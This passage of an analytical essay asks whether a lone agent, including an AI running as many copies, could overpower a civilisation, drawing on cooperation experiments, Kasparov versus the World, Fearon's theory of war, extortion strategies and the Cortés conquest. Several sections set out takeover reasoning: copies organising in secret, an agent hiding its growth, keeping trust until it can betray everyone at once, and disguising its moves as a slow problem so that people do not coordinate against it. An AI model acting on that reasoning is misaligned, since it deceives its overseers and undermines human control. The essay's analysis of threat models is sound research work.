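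Another commenter asked why ninety selfish people would accept the council's decisions when they could make deals one at a time. The author replied with the example of twelve selfish soldiers who appoint a lieutenant because they would all die without one. The commenter answered that following a lieutenant during one battle is very different from giving a majority permanent power over everything. A third commenter suggested that the village might already punish people who disobeyed. The objection matters because the cabal has power only to the extent that the villagers obey it. If the council started taking everyone's grain, eighty people might stop listening to the other ten.

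The outsiders could also vote against the cabal. If twenty of them agreed on nine candidates of their own, those candidates would each get about 20 votes from the group and another six from the remaining outsiders, easily beating the cabal. The cabal wins in the post because everyone else keeps voting as though it did not exist.

### Clever people in repeated games

Experiments can help show whether better reasoners find it easier to cooperate. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied 792 people, mostly students, in a series of games. (The final version is Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019).) In the main treatment, participants took an intelligence test and returned two days later to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers put higher and lower scorers into separate sessions without telling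 them why.

Two players who cooperated earned 48 units each per round, and two who defected earned 25 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, so a match lasted four rounds on average. When a match ended, everyone got a new anonymous partner.

Over an average match, a player could expect these totals:

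| Player's strategy | Against someone who cooperates until betrayed | Against someone who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates until betrayed | 192 | 87 |
| Always defects | 125 | 100 |

Trying to cooperate gains 67 units with a willing partner and loses 13 with an unwilling one. It therefore yields a net gain on average if more than about 16% of the other players are willing.

For roughly the first twenty rounds, the higher and lower scorers cooperated equally often. The higher scorers then began cooperating more, reaching 80–90% of the time, while the lower scorers stayed at around 40%. In the last five matches, an estimated 4% of the higher scorers were always defecting, compared with 44% of the lower scorers.

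The higher scorers started out no kinder than the lower scorers, but the groups differed most in what they did after both partners had cooperated. A player could then gain 2 units by defecting, but would lose about 69 on average if the partner retaliated for the rest of the match. Lower scorers defected slightly more often at this point, and over many matches this small difference grew large. In another game, where nobody could gain by breaking a successful arrangement, both groups cooperated equally well.

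Personality mattered less. People who scored high on agreeableness cooperated about ten percentage points more at first, but the difference mostly faded. Highly conscientious people cooperated less often, apparently because they were more cautious.

Proto and colleagues also ran shorter matches, with only a 50% chance of another round. Two cooperators could still expect 96 units each per match on average, against 50 for two defectors, but a player now did better by cooperating only if more than about 38% of the others would cooperate too. The lower scorers mostly defected, and cooperation among the higher scorers stayed level or declined in three of their four sessions.

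This result makes it seem less likely that clever people will reason their way to cooperation as Yudkowsky's ideal agents do. The students could not check how their partners reasoned, so we can infer little from the result about agents that can. But it suggests that intelligence helps ordinary people cooperate mainly when they deal with each other long enough to learn that cooperation benefits them.

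Mixed groups are a closer match for a clever agent living among ordinary people. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found more cooperation overall when people of different ability played together than when they were separated. The lower scorers earned more in mixed groups, while the higher scorers earned less than they did among themselves. So their partners' mistakes reduced the cleverer players' earnings instead of raising them. However, a game with only two choices gives a clever player few ways to exploit anyone, and a transhuman would be more capable than any of these students.

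Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell when they told players about each other's intelligence, because the cleverer players trusted less able partners less. In a game where two players have to settle on one person's favourite outcome, this information led the cleverer players to try to force their own when the stakes were fairly equal, and the pairs coordinated less well. An agent that looked down on its human allies could lose their cooperation in the same way.

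### A world champion against a crowd

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to take part. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. Kasparov moved every 48 hours. His opponents, called the World Team, then had up to a day to vote, and they played the move with the most votes. Four players aged 14 to 19 publicly recommended moves. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, when 51% of the voters chose to resign.

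The crowd that played Garry Kasparov at chess did far better than its average member could have done. According to Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World*, Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning, and the game turned decisively his way only after move 51. But the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a world team in an earlier game under a different system, so having many opponents was not enough to trouble a champion.

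Nielsen attributes the improvement to how the crowd organised itself, particularly around Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four advisers. Most of the experts ignored the team's online forum, but Krush read it, put up with the insults, and corresponded with stronger players. She built a public tree of possible moves and replies, with the best arguments for each, so people could see which ideas others had already refuted. The World Team played her recommendation on every move from 10 to 50.

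Her suggestion for move 10 was new to chess theory. Krush and Regan (1999) recall in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* that she found it on an old pocket chess set and had her trainers check it before she proposed it. The move narrowly won the vote. Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who endorsed it, then worked with her through much of the game.

Voting also limited the harm from the crowd's mistakes. On one turn, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves, but bad votes do little harm when they are spread over many moves. A position usually offers about thirty legal moves, as one commenter on the essay observed. If half the voters choose among thirty moves at random, each bad move gets less than 2% of the total vote. If the other half divide evenly between two good moves, each of those gets more than 25%. This works only when people make different mistakes. If most of the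 crowd had shared one wrong idea about the position, a move based on that idea would have won the vote.

Some readers doubted that Kasparov had played a crowd. One chess player argued that Kasparov had faced Krush, Khalifman and a few others, with thousands of people following their advice. A former voter agreed, saying that by move 18 he had stopped looking at the other recommendations. The slow pace also narrowed the gap in skill, since players could consult books and move pieces on a board instead of calculating in their heads. Kasparov also had his own advisers and computers.

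These points make the game poor evidence for the wisdom of crowds, but it is just as relevant to a contest between an agent and a civilisation. A civilisation doesn't need millions of brilliant citizens to resist a brilliant opponent if it has some very capable ones and the rest will follow them. But people may choose the wrong leaders or take too long to choose.

The World Team had to deliberate in public, and Kasparov read its discussions. A democracy that debates its defences in parliament and the press gives an opponent the same advantage, while the opponent can keep its own plans secret. In other respects the team had an easy task. It began with as many pieces as Kasparov, knew who its enemy was, and had to agree on only one move at a time. Kasparov also couldn't offer some voters a reward for changing sides.

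Later games had mixed results. Viswanathan Anand beat around 70,000 players, according to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. In a later, larger game, more than 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, to a draw in 32 moves, and Carlsen said they had played soundly throughout (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). Chess programs had become much stronger since 1999, as *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World* notes, so anyone who consulted one could have improved the crowd's play without improving its organisation.

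### Authority, trust and many copies

In May 2026 Patel argued that people misunderstand power because their intuitions have been shaped by games such as Go and Diplomacy, which reward clever planning. He thinks power in real life comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority. The presidency would be just as powerful if a duller or cleverer person held it.

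Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Citing the economist Garett Jones, he says that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, though many people like him helped Britain build an empire. National correlations are hard to interpret, because wealth also pays for the schools and food that raise test scores. Still, the pattern fits the experiments, in which clever players gained most when they could cooperate with other clever players.

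He concludes that firms run by AI are likely to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and that a single AI is unlikely to outthink the world. One reader replied that intelligence must still contribute strongly to power, since a person with an IQ of 70 could hardly become president. That's true, but it shows only that a president needs some minimum level of intelligence. Above that level, a person may gain more from a famous name or an existing party than from another ten points of IQ.

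The more serious reply, from the same reader, is that a single AI is already a group, because it can copy itself and pass its memories to the copies. Another reader, responding to a repost of Patel's essay, argued that human projects need both people who can plan and people who can control crowds, and that power tends to go to the second kind. Thousands of nearly identical copies could each do both, so a copy with a plan would not first have to win over a politician.

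Copies would also have less to fear from betrayal. Suppose that each member of a human conspiracy has a 1% chance of giving it away in a given year, independently of the others. A conspiracy of 100 people then has about a 63% chance of exposure within the year, and one of 1,000 is almost certain to be exposed. If copies really share the same goals, adding more of them doesn't multiply the risk in this way. But they would share loyalties as well as blind spots, so an argument or an offer that turned one copy against the plan might turn all of them. They would also have different experiences after copying, and could come to disagree about what to do. (AI agents in 2026 provide some evidence of how well such systems cooperate.)

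The copies still have to run on computers that other people own, and those computers need electricity, repairs and a building. Copying removes the need to find trustworthy colleagues, but somebody has to keep supplying the computers, whether out of trust, for payment or because they don't know what is running on them. An owner who becomes suspicious can turn the computers off. Patel's argument therefore applies in full to a lone human or transhuman, but it applies to copies mainly in their dealings with the people they depend on, until they control enough machinery to do without those people.

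### Opponents who never move

In stories where an agent defeats a civilisation, often only the agent acts. One example is "It buys the power companies, then the newspapers, and then it tells the government what to do." The agent coordinates its purchases perfectly, and nobody else does anything between the first sale and the last. People easily make this mistake when they have just been thinking about how badly the civilisation coordinates, because they go from assuming it will react badly to assuming it won't react at all. The village post has the same weakness, since eighty people watch ten others take over their council and never change how they vote.

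Writing down the opponent's best likely reply to each step helps test the agent's plan. If the agent buys a second power company, a rival may complain to a regulator, who may block the third purchase. The agent can lobby the regulator or buy through intermediaries, but both take time and involve more people who might reveal the plan. A plan that still works after several such replies is more credible than one that hasn't been tested against any.

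We also can't assume that the whole of humanity would unite as soon as anyone misbehaved. Suppose the newcomer in the dry valley owns the last working well and offers cheap water to half the farmers if they don't help the others. That half may accept, even though they will have no allies when the price goes up the next year. An agent could divide rival countries or parties in the same way, and someone who already controlled an agenda could also exploit voting cycles.

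But a civilisation doesn't have to unite to stop an agent. One police force or army may be enough, so the agent has to keep every sufficiently strong part of the civilisation from acting. People who coordinate badly on slow problems may also still coordinate well against an attack. The farmers may fail for decades to agree on how much water to pump, because each can cheat a little without anyone noticing. But if a stranger sets fire to their houses, they can all see what is happening and know that their neighbours see it too. An agent would therefore prefer its actions to look like a slow problem, such as the falling wells, for as long as possible, and an open threat might help its opponents organise.

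The copies stand to gain the most from acting together, because they could organise in secret while the civilisation was still arguing about whether it had an enemy. However, a single government that acted early against their computers could undo much of that lead. A lone transhuman would have to recruit humans, who could desert or report it. A lone rational human would have the same problem and less to offer recruits, and would usually do better to join an existing group and rise within it than to oppose every group alone.

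## What each side wants and will risk

An agent that could defeat a civilisation may have no reason to try, and a side that expects to lose may fight anyway. Whether they fight depends on what each side wants, what it stands to lose, and what it believes about the other.

### Gaining from recklessness

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, they each get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and get −10 each.

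Suppose a driver thinks the other will drive on with probability *p*. Swerving is then worth −*p* on average, and driving on is worth (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 1 − 11*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.1, so in one equilibrium each driver drives on 10% of the time. On average, they crash in one game out of 100, and each loses 0.1 per game.

Suppose one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other is watching. The other driver can now only choose between swerving (−1) and crashing (−10), and will swerve if rational, so the driver without a steering wheel gets 1. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up some of its own options, or by seeming too reckless to care about the consequences. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises Schelling as arguing that even a strong party's threat is credible only if that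 party can communicate its resolve and constrain its own future choices.

The reputation doesn't have to be very convincing, because a rational driver will swerve whenever the chance that the other won't is above 10%. An irrational civilisation may therefore have an advantage over a rational agent. If its generals might launch missiles in a rage, the agent has to take seriously threats that it could ignore from a calmer government. But a rational agent may also be able to commit itself irreversibly, as a driver does by throwing out the steering wheel, so the advantage goes to whichever side can do this first and be seen to do it.

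A driver who secretly gets rid of the steering wheel gains nothing. The other driver still drives on 10% of the time, so the expected payoff is still 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1. If both drivers get rid of their wheels, they crash. A driver who only pretends to have lost the wheel has to swerve if the other drives on, and nobody will believe the trick again.

Recklessness is also an advantage only while it is rare. Suppose drivers meet at random and can recognise the reckless ones, who never swerve. Sensible drivers always swerve for reckless ones, but when two sensible drivers meet, each drives on 10% of the time. If a share *q* of all drivers are reckless, then on average a reckless driver gets 1 − 11*q* and a sensible one gets −0.1 − 0.9*q*. The reckless drivers do better only while they make up less than about 11% of all drivers.

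One commenter on alyssavance's post suggested that the Nazis may have gained something from frightening people with crazy ideas, but added that a group that commits to being "scary-crazy" will probably still be crazy once it has power. Being reckless is the surest way to look reckless, but it is a bad quality in anyone running an economy.

There is little good evidence on whether leaders gain from seeming mad. Richard Nixon reportedly wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war, including use nuclear weapons. North Vietnam didn't give in, and American troops kept fighting until 1973, but that may be because Nixon wasn't convincing.

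Payne had three AI language models, all since superseded, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both players announced an intention and privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and conflicts sped up when both sides had made themselves credible. No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the violence. This looks a lot like a game of chicken in which neither driver can swerve, but simulations with language models are weak evidence of how human leaders would act.

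The simulations also suggest that a player's past caution can be a poor guide to what it will risk later. One model, GPT-5.2, seemed passive when there was no deadline and won none of its games against the other models. When there was a deadline and waiting meant losing, it won 75% of them.

### Extortion in a repeated game

A party that deals with the same partner many times can make a threat without stating it. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found strategies that force an unequal split on the other player. In their main example, two cooperators get 3 each per round and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

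Suppose an extortioner wants her surplus, meaning what she earns above 1 per round, to be three times her partner's. She only has to remember the last round and cooperate with the probabilities in this table.

| Last round | Chance that she cooperates next | Change from last round | Her surplus minus three times her partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only she cooperated | 13/26 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
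| Only her partner cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so over a long game the changes in the third column average out to zero. The last column also averages zero, because each number in it is 26 times the one to its left. Her surplus is therefore three times her partner's, whatever he does.

If the partner always cooperates, he gets about 1.91 per round and she gets about 3.73. If he always defects, they each get 1. A partner who cares only about his own earnings will therefore cooperate fully, even though she gets most of the benefit.

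Press and Dyson point out that a player who understands that his partner is extorting him can refuse to cooperate, which hurts them both, in the hope that she will settle for less. This can work only if she is paying attention. If she has left her strategy running unattended, his refusal won't change it, and he must either give in or accept the damage. Two extortioners who play each other do badly, because once both have defected, neither ever cooperates again.

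In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested these strategies on 60 students. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told whether the opponent was a person or a machine. Some programs were extortioners. Others were generous: they rewarded cooperation but were not designed to earn more than their partner. Against either kind, students would have earned the most by always cooperating.

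Students cooperated 68% of the time with the generous programs but only 34% of the time with the extortioners. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program. A student who cooperated ten percentage points less often with the strongest extortioner lost about 1.1 cents per round and cost the extortioner about 2.9 cents. The extortioners still earned more than their own partners, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners.

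An agent that expected its victims to follow their financial interests would have predicted the opposite. It might offer the farmers in the dry valley just enough water to make obedience profitable, and then find that many would rather lose a harvest than obey. But an agent that understood people better would offer more.

Extortion worked better in some conditions of a later experiment with 256 students. An extortionate program earned about 30% more than a generous one when the players knew they faced a computer and had 500 rounds to learn. It did no better than the generous one when they had only 60 rounds or didn't know they faced a computer. So people may accept terms from an impersonal system that they would refuse from a person, if they have enough time to learn that refusing doesn't help them.

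Power and goals also affect whether extortion succeeds. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that players with more power than their partners soon began to exploit them, and gained substantially from it. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, when volunteers could earn a bonus for finishing ahead of their partner, the extortioners refused to soften and their partners gave in. An agent that wants to be more powerful than everyone else is like a player with a bonus, because it may accept a smaller total for a larger lead.

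Milinski (2021) notes in *Extortion a prosocial strategy* that refusal can teach an extortioner to behave better only if the two will meet again. A civilisation facing a takeover might not get a second chance. Without one, its people may still refuse out of anger, but their refusal would have to stop the agent.

### Why rational sides go to war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why two rational states would fight, given that war destroys things they both want. Suppose they are dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

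More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability *p*, and the two sides' losses from fighting would be *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ, measured as shares of the prize. Both sides would then prefer, over war, any peaceful division that gives A a share between *p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ. Such a division exists as long as fighting causes some loss, the sides can split the prize, and neither enjoys gambling for its own sake.

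This shows that peace is possible, but not that the weaker side would like it. If an agent had a 99% chance of winning and would lose only $1 by fighting, war would be worth $98 to it, so the civilisation could keep at most $2 under any deal the agent preferred to war.

The agent's goals can also rule out a deal. In the even contest, the civilisation would give up at most $70 to avoid a fight. An agent that wanted complete control, and thought 70% of it was hardly better than nothing, would prefer to fight for everything. Fearon compares leaders like this to compulsive gamblers and doubts there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception. But an instrumentally rational agent could have such a goal, and we can't assume a transhuman would share the usual preferences of heads of state.

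Fearon's main explanations for war apply even to states with ordinary goals. One is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has a reason to lie about them. If both sides in the $100 example were sure of winning, each would expect $80 from war and no split could satisfy both. Rational people with the same information should agree on the odds, so they could avoid the war by sharing what they know. But a weak side would also claim to be strong if that got it a better deal, so neither side believes the other's claims of strength.

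Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, most Russian leaders badly underestimated the Japanese army. Japan couldn't correct them by announcing that its troops were excellent, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A transhuman that had found a way to disable an army would be in a worse position. Nobody would have seen anything like it before, so it would have trouble proving that it could do this without using the method or giving the army a chance to prepare.

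States sometimes fight to prove that they are hard to subdue. Fearon gives the examples of Finland and the Chechens, who gained that reputation by fighting losing wars against much larger opponents. A civilisation could similarly resist an agent it expected to lose to if it thought other agents were watching.

The other main explanation is that the sides can't trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to.

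Suppose the agent would win 80% of the time if it struck first but only 30% of the time if the civilisation did, and that war still costs each side $20. Striking first is then worth $60 to the agent and $50 to the civilisation. Keeping both from attacking would take $110, but there is only $100 to divide. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare between states, and that even Europe's leaders in July 1914 didn't believe they were in one. They might be more common between a hidden agent and the people who could switch it off, because each could lose almost everything to a surprise attack.

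A shift in power causes a similar problem. Suppose the two sides have $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year, and the winner of a war this year would take both. The agent has a 10% chance of winning now but will have a 90% chance next year. By then the civilisation will be too weak to refuse any demand, so the most it can get by keeping the peace is this year's $100. If the civilisation attacks now, it can expect 90% of $200 minus the war's $20 cost, or $160.

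Both sides would be better off with a deal that gave the civilisation $170 and the agent $30, since war now is worth nothing to the agent. But to keep that deal, the agent would have to hand over $70 next year, when nobody could force it to. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

An agent that is growing quickly gives a civilisation a good reason to attack it early, even if the agent has done nothing hostile. The agent can predict this, which gives it a reason to hide its growth. If the civilisation finds out, it will have even less reason to believe the agent's promises.

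Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. In principle, two claimants could toss a coin for the throne and avoid a war, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. For reasons like this, Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. Control of a civilisation may be similar, because a ruler who shares power has to trust the others not to take the rest.

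Two sides with every reason to distrust each other can still stay at peace for a long time. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

### Trading, avoiding and ignoring

On one optimistic view, a powerful AI whose goals conflicted with ours would probably cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us, as animals with different goals usually do with each other. Humans could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. We mostly avoid jellyfish, because swimming somewhere else is easier than exterminating them, and we ignore plankton. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy humans, but also easier to trade with them or avoid them, so supporters of this view see no reason to think it would make destruction more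 likely.

This is a useful correction to arguments that assume an agent able to win a war will choose to fight one. An agent that depends on human workers has a strong reason to trade with them, and even a much stronger agent may not want to suffer the losses of a war it can avoid. But the argument has three weak premises.

The relevant comparison for an agent and a civilisation is between species that want the same thing, and those pairs have a much worse record of coexisting than most. Humans leave plankton alone partly because we don't want to build on the open ocean. Many rainforest species are disappearing because people want the land, without anyone needing to be hostile to them.

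The second premise is that greater ability leaves the balance between the options unchanged, but ability doesn't make every option easier by the same amount. In Fearon's example, raising one side's chance of winning from 50% to 99% and cutting its costs from $20 to $1 raised the least it would accept to avoid a war from $30 to $98. Even if greater ability doesn't make war more likely, it makes the terms of peace worse for the other side.

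The third is that humans would have something to sell. Bees are safe while pollinating crops by machine costs more than keeping bees. Similarly, people could earn a living from an agent only while their work cost it less than the alternatives, and a more capable agent would have more alternatives. (Supporters answer that it would also think of new jobs for us, which is possible, but gives no idea of how many or at what wage.)

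The optimistic view also counts domestication as a good outcome if the agent treats us well. That may be right about welfare, but a civilisation has still been outmatched if an agent keeps it as people keep cats and it can't change this by organising against the agent, however comfortable it is.

### Whether ruthlessness makes up for bad reasoning

In the 2009 thread, one commenter thought that "not being nice" was an important reason for the success of the Nazis and of European empires, and that the discussion had missed it. An agent without ethical limits can reach its goals more directly and with fewer resources, which the commenter suggested might make up for irrationality.

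The first part is true if nobody else reacts. An agent that can choose any available action can always do at least as well as one that has ruled some out, because it can ignore the extra options. But this assumes that it chooses well, and an irrational agent with no scruples has more ways to ruin itself. Ruthlessness therefore adds most to the power of agents that already reason well.

Other people do react, sometimes by withdrawing their trust. Suppose a shop buys $100 of goods on credit with each order and makes a $10 profit on it. A dishonest owner can keep $100 once by refusing to pay, but an honest owner will have earned more than that after eleven orders. If suppliers know from the start that the owner has no scruples, they won't deliver even the first order on credit.

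This protects people less well against an agent that needs their trust only until it wins. Such an agent could pay every bill for years, then betray everyone at once. People might suspect that it planned to, but an honest agent would have behaved the same way up to that point.

Cruelty also gives opponents a reason to keep fighting. A threat works in Chicken because a driver who swerves loses 1 and a driver who crashes loses 10. If drivers lose 10 even when they swerve, they have no reason to swerve. A commenter in the thread made a similar point about the war in the east, where German brutality arguably made resistance to the death inevitable. Cruelty can also unite enemies who would otherwise have stayed apart, so the agent can no longer fight them one group at a time.

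Famous conquerors are also a misleading sample of ruthless people, just as famous winners were misleading in the argument about rationality. Plenty of ruthless people end up in prison or are killed by their own allies, and few people read about them. Ruthlessness probably helps most when an attack is quick and the victims can't retaliate, and least when the agent needs years of willing help.

### Goals hidden in the word "rational"

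Whether a rational agent would share a prize or fight for all of it depends on what it wants. An agent that values half the prize highly will share, but one that values only total control may not. People often use "rational" as if it described these goals. Those who say a rational agent would see that war is wasteful and agree to share are assuming a goal without stating it, and so are those who say it would never settle for half.

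The more rational side is also not necessarily the tougher negotiator. In Chicken, a driver known to be rational loses to one who can't or won't swerve. Better reasoning helps an agent notice this and look for a way to commit itself in advance, but there may not be one. Claims about how rationality affects bargaining are easier to judge once somebody has written down what each side gets from every outcome, including a fight, and what it expects the other to do. If an argument works just as well with "rational" changed to "greedy" or "cautious", its conclusion doesn't depend on rationality.

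The lone human could be killed and has little to threaten anyone with, so would nearly always do better by trading than by fighting. The lone transhuman would also gain from trade at first because it needs other people, but as it grew stronger it would have more reason to hide its strength and the civilisation would have more reason to attack. The copies could take risks that neither of the others could. In a game of chicken, if the group loses only 0.5 when one copy dies in a crash, less than the 1 it would lose by swerving, driving on is the better choice whatever the other driver does. This no longer holds if the civilisation can destroy all the copies at once.

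## Checking the answer against history

Most of the evidence so far comes from games, experiments and invented numbers. People who argue about whether an agent could overpower a civilisation more often appeal to history. They repeatedly cite humans' control over other animals, the European conquests of the early sixteenth century, and the Nazi seizure of power in Germany. How far each case applies to the agent depends on what caused the outcome in that case.

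### Humans and other animals

Humans are much cleverer than other large animals and decide whether most of them live or die. Some people infer that a mind that exceeded ours by as much as ours exceeds a chimpanzee's would control us just as easily. This assumes that humans gained their power because each of them could reason well.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues instead that humans owe most of their power to culture, meaning skills and knowledge that people copy from one another and improve over many generations. His evidence includes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well.

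In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people who lived there made flour from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers copied them. But nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers apparently missed some of the steps that make it safe, so they grew weaker however much they ate. Burke and Wills died, and King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The Yandruwandha method worked even though nobody there knew about vitamins, and the explorers could hardly have discovered it by reasoning.

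Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition is a more famous example but a weaker one. Ice trapped his two ships near King William Island in 1846, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. But land that fed a few small groups of expert hunters might not have fed a hundred more people, however much they knew.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because a chimpanzee raised at Cooper Creek would never have learned to make the flour. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning from a demonstration. Human adults would have beaten the chimpanzees at everything, partly because other people had taught them. So human brains matter too, and one of their most important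 abilities is learning from other people.

The timing also counts against individual intelligence as the main cause. Humans like us have existed for roughly 300,000 years, but they began farming only about 12,000 years ago and building steam engines about 300 years ago, and nobody thinks that people suddenly became much cleverer in between. Long before farming, though, humans had reached Australia and the Arctic and had probably helped to wipe out the mammoths, while chimpanzees never left Africa. Some sceptics therefore exaggerate when they say that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for most of their history.

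The comparison with animals supports the idea that a lone transhuman could win less than it seems to, because it took millions of people thousands of years to gain control over other species. A single human without tools or companions is in danger from a leopard. Unlike the first humans, who had to discover nearly everything, the transhuman could read what the civilisation has already written down. But it would still lack the many skills that people pass on only by showing each other, and its opponents would have the same books.

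### Five hundred Spaniards and their allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, and by August 1521 he had destroyed the Aztec empire, which had millions of subjects. In the 2020 AI Impacts essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo used this case to argue that a small force can sometimes conquer a huge region with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. He added that it can do so even when its members know little about the region and quarrel with each other.

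His other examples were Francisco Pizarro, who entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men.

Cortés first fought the Tlaxcaltecs, who had kept their independence from the Aztecs for decades, and then allied with them. In November 1519 he entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest. He took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage and tried to rule through him. The following spring the governor of Cuba sent a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who defeated it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors. Meanwhile, the deputy he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred Aztec nobles at a festival. The city rose against the Spaniards, who fought their way out on the night of 30 June 1520 with heavy losses.

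| Stage of the campaign | Spaniards | Native allies with them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, April 1519 | About 500 | None | Began the march inland |
| Return to Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | About 1,300 | At least 2,000 | Fled the city |
| Final siege, May–August 1521 | About 1,000 | 80,000–200,000 | Captured the city |

Cortés had more Spaniards when he lost Tenochtitlan than when he captured it. In the final siege, they made up between one in 80 and one in 200 of his army. The archaeologist David Carballo concludes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies, and calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire a "blatant falsehood". The Tlaxcaltecs alone supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, local knowledge and a refuge after the retreat.

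They also had good reasons to think they were using the Spaniards. Carballo explains that empires in the region usually taxed the peoples they defeated without trying to run their politics or religion. A Tlaxcaltec leader could therefore expect that helping some well-armed foreigners would remove an old enemy and leave Tlaxcala free. This was partly right, since Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century, but Spain gradually imposed much more direct control than its allies had expected.

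This is consistent with Kokotajlo's view that winning allies was the conquistadors' most important skill. But the winning side had roughly as many soldiers as the losing side, so the example doesn't show 500 people overcoming an army hundreds of times larger.

### Smallpox, steel and experience

Matthew Barnett responded to Kokotajlo's essay by arguing that disease was the main cause of the conquests. European diseases, to which Native Americans had no immunity, may eventually have killed more than 90% of them. Kokotajlo replied that a loss of 90% would still have left the empires vastly larger than the forces attacking them, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. Barnett answered that a society that has just lost 90% of its people doesn't work like an intact society a tenth of the size, because its chain of command has collapsed. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos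 & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories.

The dates of the smallpox epidemic help settle part of this dispute. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, compared sixteenth-century accounts by Spaniards with those in Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. Smallpox arrived on the coast with Narváez's expedition in April or May 1520 and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. By then Cortés had captured an emperor, made his most important alliance and fled the city. The epidemic can't explain his early successes, but it may have done a lot to turn his defeat into victory.

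The epidemic also killed far fewer than 90% of the population at this stage. Another historian, Francis Brooks, had called it mild. McCaa disagrees and thinks the death rate was several times higher than in Europe, but below half.

Even so, Barnett was right about the damage to leadership. Cuitlahuac, the ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, died of smallpox after 80 days on the throne, about a month before Cortés returned to attack. New Aztec rulers normally secured the loyalty of their subject towns by raiding them. Cuitlahuac's young successor had no time to do this, so Cortés could win over the towns one by one. Smallpox killed leaders on Cortés's side too, but local people asked him to approve their replacements, according to letters he wrote to impress the king. McCaa quotes a military history that describes Cortés's victory as "more political than military".

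Cortés was also very lucky. An expedition sent to arrest him brought both the reinforcements that more than doubled the number of Spaniards in his army and the epidemic that killed his best opponent. He used the opportunity well, but nobody could have planned it in 1519.

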